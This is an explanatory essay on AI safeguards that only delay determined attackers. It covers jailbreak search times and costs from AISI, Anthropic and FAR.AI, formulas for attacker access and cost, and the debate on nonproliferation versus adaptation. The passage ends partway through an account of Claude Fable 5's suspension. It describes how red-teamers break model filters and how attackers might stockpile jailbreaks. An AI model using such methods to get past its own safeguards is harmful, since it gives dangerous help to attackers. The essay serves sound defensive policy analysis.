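# The value of safeguards that only delay determined adversaries

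## How a safeguard that can be broken still buys time

A delaying safeguard is a barrier that its builder expects to slow a determined adversary or make the attack more expensive, but not to prevent it permanently. Bank safes, copy protection on video games, and many of the barriers around advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are delaying safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and users find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A jailbreak is universal if it works across a whole class of harmful requests. Companies also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the ones they rate as dangerous, but skilled attackers look for ways around those too. Thieves can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter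 it. A rival without the weights can train its own model on the better model's outputs, which engineers call distillation. Governments restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, but smugglers carry some across the border.

A determined adversary is an opponent with the skill, money and patience to keep trying after the first failures. Most of these barriers will probably fail against such an opponent sooner or later, but they can still be worth building, just as safes are worth building even though a skilled burglar can eventually open them.

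A safeguard that can be broken still helps, partly because most people who might misuse a system are not determined. Someone who types a dangerous question, gets a refusal and gives up has been stopped, even if a professional could have broken the safeguard. The professional needs more time and effort to get through, and the developer may notice the attempts. Whether it can notice them depends on where the model runs. Adam Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that a developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch who its users are and what they do with it, and can change the model, limit access or take it offline. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, cannot watch users this way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for treating AI as a matter of national security, suggests two measures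 on which the same filter could score very differently: the number of attempts before a jailbreak succeeds, and the time a company needs to notice that a hired tester is abusing its service.

When someone breaks a filter on a hosted model, the company can find the jailbreak, block it and ban the account. If the weights have been stolen or published, nobody can recall them to repair the safeguards.

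### The shorter of two times

How much delay a barrier buys depends on two quantities. Time to break is how long the adversary needs to defeat the barrier itself. Time to substitute is how long until the adversary can get the same capability another way, for instance from a freely downloadable model that has caught up. Both clocks start on the day the adversary would have had the capability if there had been no barrier. The adversary takes whichever route opens sooner, so:

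time gained = min(time to break, time to substitute)

Suppose a company releases a model that could help criminals break into computer networks, and puts filters on it. Determined attackers get through the filters after 2 months, and an open-weight model of equal ability appears 5 months after the release. The filters have delayed the attackers by 2 months. Far better filters that held for 12 months would have delayed them by only 5, because from the fifth month the attackers could use the open-weight model instead.

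So a laboratory test of how long a filter holds gives only an upper limit on the delay. The actual delay also depends on other developers, especially on the capability gap, which is the number of months by which one group of models trails another on the same tests. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the most capable models of the day. If the gap is the same for a dangerous skill as for general tests, no filter on a leading model can add much more than a year of delay.

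How long a safeguard delays misuse depends on the adversary. In the invented case, the 2-month filters hold back a casual misuser who would never find a jailbreak until the open-weight model arrives at 5 months, which is the longest delay they can provide. But if the attackers who broke the filters post a universal jailbreak on a public forum, casual misusers can use it immediately, and the company's speed of repair then matters more than the filters' original strength. If the company fixes the flaw within days and the attackers need 2 more months to find another, the filters will have delayed misuse by close to 4 months in total.

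### What the time is worth

The value of a month of delay varies. The net value of a delaying safeguard is the harm it avoids during the delay, plus the later harm that people prevent with defences they finish in that time, minus the burden of maintaining the safeguard. That burden includes computing power, staff and false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. For example, a filter aimed at terrorists can stop a biologist from getting an answer about a virus.

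A safeguard stops delaying determined adversaries once they break it, but it can go on stopping casual misusers. To use invented numbers, suppose criminals with a certain AI capability would steadily do $10 million of damage a month through many small frauds. Filters that cost $3 million a month hold them off for 2 months, avoiding $20 million of damage for $6 million. If the company keeps the filters for a full year, they cost $36 million, which is more than the damage they avoid unless they also prevent at least $16 million of damage by casual misusers.

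Now suppose a group is planning a single attack on a power company, which would do $500 million of damage, and is willing to wait. If the company replaces its vulnerable software within seven weeks, a two-month delay makes the attackers arrive too late. If the replacement takes three months, the attack comes two months later and does the same damage. Delaying a single patient attacker therefore helps only if the defenders finish their work in time, whereas delaying steady harm helps even if nobody uses the time.

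Burglary-resistant safes are built to withstand a single attack for a set time. UL (2009), the American testing organisation once called Underwriters Laboratories, lists the classes in a bulletin to its safe standard, UL 687. They run from TL-15, through TL-30 and others, up to TXTL-60X6, which must resist torches and explosives as well as tools. The first number in each class is the time in minutes. In the TL-15 test, according to *A TL Rated Safe Guide* by the manufacturer American Security, two skilled attackers work on the door with a set list of tools. The safe passes if after 15 minutes they have neither opened it nor cut a hole of six square inches, about the size of a fist. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe. The dealer Safe and Vault Store notes that a real burglary takes far longer, because burglars stop, change tools and listen for noises.

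A safe that resists burglars for fifteen minutes protects nearly everything in it if an alarm brings the police in ten, but it is no use in an empty building with no alarm, where the burglars have all night. The owner can use the rating to work out how fast help must come, and an owner whose police take forty minutes needs a different safe. A plain TL-15 rating covers the door and front face; only the classes marked X6 cover the body as well. Any figure for the time to break an AI safeguard should likewise state how skilled the attackers were, which tools they had, and which way in they tried.

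Copy protection shows the other half of the calculation, the steady harm. Denuvo is software that ties a PC game to the buyer's hardware so that pirated copies will not run. Its maker, Irdeto, advertises in *Video Game Anti-Piracy* that it will "significantly delay cracking" and so protect revenue around a game's launch. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated what that delay is worth in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (*Entertainment Computing*). He studied 86 games with Denuvo that were released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, he used Steam reviews and player counts as proxies for weekly sales, which publishers do not release.

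The comparison could mislead if pirates cracked the most popular games first, because early-cracked and late-cracked games would then differ in more than the date of the crack. Volckmann looked for traits that predict a fast crack and found none. TechSpot reports that popularity, price, genre and game mechanics made no difference, as long as pirates were interested in the game. He therefore treated the timing as close to random, which lets the comparison stand in for an experiment. This is reasonable, though a trait he did not measure could still bias the comparison. The method also depends on the number of reviews per sale staying about the same after a crack.

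A crack in the first week cost a game about 20 percent of its revenue. A crack after six weeks cost about 5 percent, and after twelve weeks the loss was close to zero. Press accounts differ on the averages. TechSpot reports that Denuvo protected about 15 percent of total revenue across the games, while heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* gives 15 percent as the mean shortfall of cracked games in their first twelve weeks, with a median of 20 percent. But both show that the value of another week of protection falls quickly and then runs out. Volckmann saw "little justification" for keeping Denuvo beyond three months, given its technical side effects and how much players dislike it. Publishers including Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix remove it some months after launch.

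Publishers that use Denuvo only need to keep selling games during the twelve weeks it gives them, because by the end most of the people who would pay have paid. A dangerous AI capability does not lose its value in this way. A method for breaking into a water plant is as useful to an attacker in the twelfth week as in the first, unless somebody has fixed the plant. The Denuvo calculation is a fair guide to the value of delay for fraud and other steady misuse. For the rare catastrophic attack, the safe and its alarm are a better model, because the value of delay depends on who responds and how quickly.

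### Denial or adaptation

Two camps agree about the danger but disagree on that question. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that AI will often favour the attacker. A pathogen spreads faster than scientists can develop a cure. Critical infrastructure suffers from "patch lag", meaning its software can stay unrepaired for years or decades because the system cannot stop running or the firm that wrote the software no longer exists. An attacker needs only one hole, so the defender must close them all. They conclude that states should keep dangerous AI from terrorists, as they do fissile material. They propose tracking AI chips like enriched uranium, securing model weights, and putting filters and identity checks on the models that companies offer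 to the public. They think keeping weights safe from a rival superpower is implausible, so they aim to stop well-funded terrorists and rogue insiders.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, accepts almost all of this in her reply, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI may well make catastrophic attacks easier, that enough people would try them, and that society is not ready. But she rejects nonproliferation as the remedy, at least over any period longer than a couple of years, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling.

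Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had worked out why it falls. A developer invests a sum of money *i* in computing. The price of hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the quality of the algorithms turns the operations into performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The cost of training an AI model to a fixed level of performance falls as chips and algorithms improve. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed score in image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of a fixed result by a factor of about 3.6 each year, or roughly 160 over four years. Actual costs fell at a similar rate. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard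 test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The formula implies two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had earlier described for training data. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields more performance over time, so the biggest spenders move ahead while everyone else catches up to where they were. A new capability appears first at a large laboratory, then at firms with moderate budgets, and finally among individuals. Pilz and colleagues note that this gives society some warning, since large developers will usually encounter a dangerous capability before terrorists do.

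Running a model gets cheaper over time, as does training one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch adds that the fall might slow, since models below a certain size are probably too small for some work. Other estimates also show costs falling, but at widely varying rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls from about 3-fold on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

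Toner's conclusion depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most capable systems at any moment, whatever they can do. Those systems need enormous computing clusters, which a government can find and restrict. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox in a garage, and that level gets cheaper to reach over time. She asks the reader to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective. In her view, terrorist misuse of AI is a fixed-capability problem, so the uranium analogy fails in the case where Hendrycks and colleagues rely on it.

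The distinction seriously weakens their proposals, but not all of them fail. Chip controls cannot stop someone from putting eight graphics cards in a basement, but Toner thinks they might limit how many players can build the clusters that train frontier models.

She proposes relying on what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between knowing that a dangerous capability is coming and when it becomes widely available, rather than on lasting denial. She argues that defenders should use this time for large, mostly unglamorous work. For computer security, her examples include warning infrastructure operators and helping them rework their practices, getting the newest models into defensive tools, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, she mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, stocks of protective equipment, and better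 disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in either field and that the lists only illustrate the scale she has in mind.

People can lengthen a buffer by making it end later or start earlier. Delaying safeguards make it end later. Toner welcomes limited efforts of that kind, including the habit of keeping new frontier models closed while open equivalents arrive months or years later. Forecasting makes the buffer start earlier. In the invented case, suppose that in January researchers foresee the hacking capability that arrives in July, and the filters hold off determined attackers until September. Defenders then have eight months before the first of those attackers gets through, six from the forecast and two from the filters. Improving the forecast might cost less than extending the delay.

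Such forecasts are sometimes accurate. In early 2025 a group of security researchers predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI security landscape* (2026) reports that several leading models then scored around 80 percent and Anthropic's Mythos scored 93 percent. But a score on a coding test is not yet a warning that a utility can act on. Toner looks instead to uplift trials, in which a company measures how much its model helps people with the steps towards a weapon. She judged from OpenAI's own biology tests that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun.

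It is hard to say how far apart the two sides are. Toner writes that Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly want to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. Much of their chapter supports that reading, since it calls for a definitive international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist and sets no date for lifting it. Yet their appendix concedes that nonproliferation "is not a permanent defense" and that it gives policymakers time to build resilience and more durable defences. That is close to Toner's own position, and she remarks that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want a year or two of delay. The remaining difference is one of emphasis, but it affects budgets. If denial is the plan, the money goes to guarding chips and weights, whereas if it only buys time to adapt, most of the money should go to hospitals,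 utilities and software maintainers.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing open weights in tiers, based on tested risk and demonstrated safety, while investing in both technical safeguards and societal preparedness. It also finds that developers have no common standard for deciding when a release is safe, so for now the least cautious developer may determine when a buffer ends.

Toner acknowledges limits to her argument. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she is not optimistic that society would cope. Even with a single threat, the buffer might not help. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, ending the buffer before anyone has used it, or infrastructure operators might be unable to change. Her argument also covers only people misusing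 AI, not AI systems escaping human control, a danger for which she sees no comparable record of societies adapting in time.

One popular way to use the buffer is to have the best models defend against weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues give reasons to expect this to work only in some cases. Some fields favour attack so strongly that the stronger model may still fail. For example, even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one designed. The leader's advantage also shrinks once extra performance stops being useful, although leaders can still run many more copies. Finally, a defensive system may need access to sensitive networks or private messages, which the law may not allow.

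### Objections to buying time

A safeguard that only delays steady misuse still prevents harm, since a month without fraud is a month's damage that never happens. Against a single patient attacker, it only postpones harm, as critics most often complain, unless a defence is finished in the interval. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a patch lag that makes this difficult. If utilities leave holes open for years, a delay of a few months will not be enough to fix them. That weakens Toner's hope of adapting and, equally, the claim that nonproliferation gives time for resilience. It would push sensible defenders towards measures that do not need every operator to act, such as screening at the few companies that make synthetic DNA. Testing the value of delay would require dated evidence of how many systems operators fixed before the first determined attackers got through, and of how many of those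 fixes would have come just as soon without the delay.

Another worry is that safeguards create false confidence. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* raises a version of this worry in criticising an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It argues that open models, whose guardrails users can easily strip out, are likely to undermine most or all of the defences he proposes. A government that judged the danger by the filters on the leading hosted models would be badly wrong from the day an equally capable open model appeared. Researchers could test whether safeguards really create false confidence by checking whether spending on patching and disease monitoring stalls after companies announce stronger filters, and how far officials' estimates of a filter's strength exceed what testers find. Makers of safes partly address the problem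 by rating a safe for the time it should resist a break-in, such as fifteen minutes, which makes it difficult for buyers to trust it too much.

Turning customers away may also make the substitute arrive sooner, because they take their money and attention to the alternative and help it grow. The time to substitute in the rule then depends partly on the barrier. Suppose the filters in the invented case bring the open-weight model forward from the fifth month to the fourth. Attackers who break the filters in 2 months are unaffected, but casual misusers get the capability a month sooner, and the company can't monitor anyone who has moved to a downloaded copy. The 12-month filters would be useful for four months instead of five.

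This is difficult to test because the access effect produces substitutes even without denial, so a rival product appearing after a restriction is weak evidence that the restriction caused it. Better evidence would be investors citing the restriction as their reason for investing, or open equivalents arriving sooner for withheld capabilities than for those on general sale. The objection is probably strongest where a barrier shuts out a whole country that has the money to build its own supply, as export controls on AI chips do.

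## Jailbreak defences and what it costs to break them

Hosted chatbots have some of the best-measured delaying safeguards in AI, because governments and companies pay people to break them and record how long it takes. The safeguards come in layers. During training, developers reward a model for refusing dangerous requests, and some also teach it to reason about the rules before it answers. Once the model is on sale, developers add classifiers, monitoring and account bans.

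Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example of the filtering layer. The company writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with, such as college chemistry homework, and what it may not, such as making the most tightly controlled chemicals. It then trains the classifiers on example conversations generated from these rules. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version, from 2025, cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. That is enough to stop most casual misusers, but if each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, someone who tried 16 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. A universal jailbreak is much harder to find, though a participant in Anthropic's public contest found one.

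### Hours of expert work

Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, attack leading models and tell the companies what they find. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. By then, the experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

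The institute also compared two leading models released six months apart. For each model, it timed how long an expert needed to find a single attack that made the model comply with most of a set of requests about biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes for the first model, because they could use an already public attack. The second needed a new attack, and finding it took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

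This is a real improvement, but the comparison covers only two models on one of the most heavily defended subjects. The 10 minutes also don't include the work of discovering the public attack. And AISI cautions that a compliant answer isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his work leading AISI's team of attackers, Xander Davies calls the hours needed to break a model "a pretty rough metric". One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes improved resistance to companies' spending on safeguards, since smarter models have not turned out to be much harder to break. In data from a public attack contest, a model's score on a standard science test explained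 only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted.

By 2026 some of that spending seems to have gone to computer security. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That is far longer than the 10 minutes he had given for subjects other than biology, although the models differed and the standard of success may have too. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives no time for those newer OpenAI models, because the testers ran them with the cyber safeguards switched off.

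Jailbreaks took longer to find in Anthropic's own tests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, paid people to find universal jailbreaks that would get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Against the older design, which used separate classifiers for questions and answers, participants found four attacks that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimate. Against a newer classifier that reads the answer together with the question, they found one, which took 100 hours.

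A cheaper two-stage version then withstood attacks by the paid participants, but expert attackers outside the programme broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers have found one serious weakness in the final version and no universal jailbreak. Each of these comparisons depends on a handful of successful attacks, so the direction is more reliable than the ratios.

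Breaking a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on the older system using graduate-level science questions, and the model's score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. They don't expect this effect to last, since attackers can probably find methods that do less damage. AISI's experts already got answers close to full quality.

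### The price of a search

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured in dollars what it costs to break models' safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose the other 500. They ran the attacks against four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The test set had 72 dangerous requests in each of five fields: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and computer attacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in one field.

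The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even among the attacks the expert chose.

The headline price is what the team spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks that the random search found. It comes to $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who works through the attacks one by one and stops at the first success:

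cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × *n* × *r*

Here *c* is the price of one query. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, and the share *s* that does well enough goes on to a full test of 103 requests, enough to be statistically confident that the attack is reliable. On average the attacker works through *n* candidates before one passes. The factor *r* raises the cost if the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because a model with one weakness is harder to break than one with ten.

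As an invented example, suppose a query costs 10 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the short test, one in 20 is universal, and *r* is 2. Testing a candidate then takes 17.5 queries on average, which costs $1.75, and the whole search costs $70.

By this method, breaking Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 in the four fields where it failed, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost between $307 and $581. These figures depend heavily on the method. For computer attacks, the estimate for Grok 4.5 is $24 by simple division, $206 for the step-by-step attacker, and $954 for an attacker who skips the short test. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

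For the two strongest models, the figure is instead a probable minimum. The search found no universal jailbreaks, so the formula would have given an infinite cost. FAR.AI therefore asked how common such jailbreaks could be without the search finding any. If the attacks had contained three on average, the chance of finding none would be about 5 percent, and putting three into the formula gives $14,200. The same figure appears for every field where the search found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5, because it depends on how much FAR.AI searched. The true cost could be far higher.

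It could also be lower for someone using other methods. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts, although these work best against strong defences. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Skill made a large difference even with fixed attacks. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the expert's 500 combinations (77 percent) were universal, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. An expert would need one or two tries to find a universal combination, while a random search would need about 16.

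These sums cover only the fees for running the models. They leave out the attacker's wages and the cost of building the toolkit and replacing banned accounts, so they are not market prices. A seller of jailbreaks would also set prices according to how many buyers there were and how soon the company was likely to fix the flaw.

Biology may be less secure than the leaderboard makes it look. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every field, but the technical report lists no universal biology jailbreak for that model, and the random search found none for any of the four models. However, the automated graders missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks that human reviewers identified. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67 percent and fail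 the three-quarters test. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, because the same graders counted ten attacks on the earlier Grok 4.3 as universal in biology.

### From search time to access

A company can repair a filter on a hosted model, so finding a jailbreak does not give the attacker permanent access. Suppose a new jailbreak takes *A* days to find, and the company takes *D* days to detect and repair it, after which the attacker starts again. In every cycle of *A* + *D* days, the attacker has access for *D* of them:

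share of time with access = *D* / (*A* + *D*)

If *A* is 30 and *D* is 5, the attacker has access 14 percent of the time. If *A* falls to 1, the share rises to 83 percent. The share depends only on the ratio of the two times, so halving the repair time reduces it as much as doubling the time needed to find a jailbreak.

The next table applies the formula to the measured search times, counting eight hours as a working day. The repair times are invented, and the tests had different standards of success.

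| Test | Search time | Access if repair takes 5 working days | 1 working day | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, first model | 10 minutes | over 99% | 98% | 86% |
| AISI, second model | 7 hours | 85% | 53% | 13% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, older classifiers | 27 hours | 60% | 23% | 4% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, newer classifier | 100 hours | 29% | 7% | 1% |

The benefit of AISI's 40-fold improvement varies greatly across the columns. If repairs take a week, it cuts the attacker's access from over 99 percent to 85 percent, which is hardly worth having. If repairs take an hour, it cuts access from 86 percent to 13 percent.

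The repair time is harder to measure from outside than the search time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking, and has proposed a scale for their severity. Criminals don't report the jailbreaks they use, so in those cases *D* depends on whether the company's monitoring detects the misuse, and an attacker who uses a jailbreak sparingly might keep it for months.

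The formula also understates the attacker's access, because it assumes the attacker waits for a repair before searching again. A sensible attacker would look for the next jailbreak while the current one still works. Access would then be *D*/*A*, up to a limit of 100 percent, which raises the 14 percent to 17 and the 83 percent to 100. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* that there are so many possible jailbreaks that two people searching separately never find the same one. If so, a group of attackers could build up a stock of jailbreaks, and fixing one would leave the others working. Account bans would then matter more, because a ban interrupts the attacker whichever jailbreak comes next.

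The value of interrupting an attacker depends on how much help the attacker needs. Davies concentrates on universal jailbreaks because some harmful projects take many exchanges with a model. If a project needs 60 days of access, and each jailbreak takes 30 days to find (*A*) and works for 5 days before it is repaired (*D*), the attacker needs 12 jailbreaks and finishes after 420 days, 360 days later than with uninterrupted access. If *A* is 1, the delay is only 12 days. An attacker who needs a single answer gets it with the first jailbreak, after 30 days in the first case and one day in the second, so the speed of repair makes no difference.

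Even the 360 days would shrink in practice because the attacker could substitute an open model. AISI's trends report put open models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap held for the skill in question, the attacker would switch to a downloaded model long before the 420 days were up, and the filters would have delayed the attacker by four to eight months at most.

### What $14,000 buys, and from whom

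Seven hours and $14,000 are both unrealistic estimates for a novice. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, and FAR.AI's costs apply to someone who already has its toolkit. Most novices probably couldn't break a well-defended model at any price they would pay. Their best chance is to copy a published attack, as AISI's expert did in the 10-minute case, but that would work only until the company fixed the flaw, which could take a few days.

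A criminal group can hire someone with the necessary skill, and $14,000 is a small expense for it. The hypothetical fraudsters in the earlier example, who did $10 million of damage a month, would do $14,000 of damage in about an hour. Interruptions would hurt them more than the expense, because steady fraud needs reliable access and they would lose accounts and time with every ban. Raising the price of a jailbreak from $58 to $14,000 would not deter this group, though it might deter small gangs that make a few thousand dollars a month.

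Either cost would be negligible for a state. It could employ a team like AISI's full time, keep several jailbreaks in reserve and use each one only when it mattered. Filters would delay it by days, if at all, and would mainly give the company a chance to detect the operation.

Money spent on one model's filters also does little if a rival's model can do the same job. In July 2026, an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit who wanted help with a chemical weapon could expect to spend about $100 jailbreaking Grok 4.5. The $14,000 cost of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 would matter only for tasks that Fable 5 could do and Grok 4.5 could not. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the attacker's search as a race in which someone refused by one model will probably try others until they give up, attract attention or find one that is vulnerable. The search takes longer if several companies have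 good filters, but one company's poor filters can be enough to end it.

Strengthening the weakest capable model would therefore usually delay attackers more than improving the strongest. Anthropic and OpenAI can't do this for their rivals, so Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard built from defences that some developers already run. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it of the models they buy. Such a standard would help less where a capable model is free to download. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that an attacker could reuse one fixed prompt across many requests, and the developer cannot patch copies already downloaded.

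The argument is weakest in biology. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four hosted models, so if the graders did not miss too much, an attacker would have had no easy alternative among them. Strong filters could give a real delay there, until an open model became good enough.

### What companies and users pay

Anthropic reports that the first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 more refusals per million harmless requests. For a hypothetical model that cost $100 million a year to run, the filtering would have added nearly $24 million.

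The classifier that reads questions and answers together was stronger but cost about 50 percent more than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by screening in two stages. In their first version, a small classifier read everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one that cost three times as much. Together, the two stages cost about 0.43 (1/3 + 1/10) times as much as running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

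In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computing. Anthropic reports that the whole system adds about 1 percent to computing and refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests over a month of real traffic. The invented company would now pay $1 million and refuse 500 of every million harmless requests.

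At these prices, filters on a hosted model are cheap for the delay they provide. Computing was by far the larger part of the original cost, and that part has nearly disappeared. Staff to monitor accounts and to find and fix jailbreaks probably now cost more than running the classifiers, but the access formula suggests that the staff are worth paying for.

A filter on weapons questions rarely affects someone planning a holiday, so most of the 500 blocked requests probably come from biologists, chemists and doctors whose ordinary work resembles what the filter is designed to block. The average refusal rate across all traffic therefore understates how often the filter blocks them.

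AISI also notes that misuse may be easier to filter without blocking good uses when few harmless requests resemble it. Computer security is harder to filter this way because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. The low refusal rates of weapons filters are therefore a poor guide to how many legitimate requests equally strict hacking filters would block.

### Time for other defences

In his March 2026 interview, Irving described the usual plan for preventing misuse. Developers use safeguards to gain "a window" in which society can try to harden itself against attacks. The plan also includes restricting some models to vetted users, and outside defences such as better computer security and pandemic preparation. Irving did not think the safeguards were very strong, pointed out that open models were also quite good, and said people should be uncertain whether the plan would work.

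He still wanted companies to build the safeguards. His team had broken every model whose defences it tested, but it took longer where a company had tried hard. He thought the extra difficulty helped by delaying access and reducing the number of people who get through in practice. This is the judgement of someone who has watched many attacks. The measured times support his claim that the safeguards make attacks harder, but they don't show how many would-be attackers gave up.

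AISI's trends report uses Toner's term, the adaptation buffer, for the gap that strong defences on the most capable and widely used models can create. The filters are strongest in biology, where some of the other defences are also the slowest to build. A gap of four to eight months is enough for a synthetic DNA company to start screening its orders, or for a hospital to buy masks. A broad-spectrum vaccine usually takes years to develop, so filters on this year's models will not hold attackers off until one is ready unless researchers started on it long ago.

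## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over one jailbreak

When a new jailbreak appears, companies usually repair the filter while the model stays on sale. In June 2026, however, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 over one reported jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading model. The dispute was about what standard a safeguard should meet when its developer says in advance that some people will get past it.

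### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block access to those skills.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the filters. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the bypass to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. The White House asked the National Security Agency for a review. Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the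 agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails.

On Friday 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 that afternoon, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The government treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

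Lutnick seems to have intended the order to make the model unavailable. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a call that evening that the order meant the model could not remain available, Lutnick answered, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

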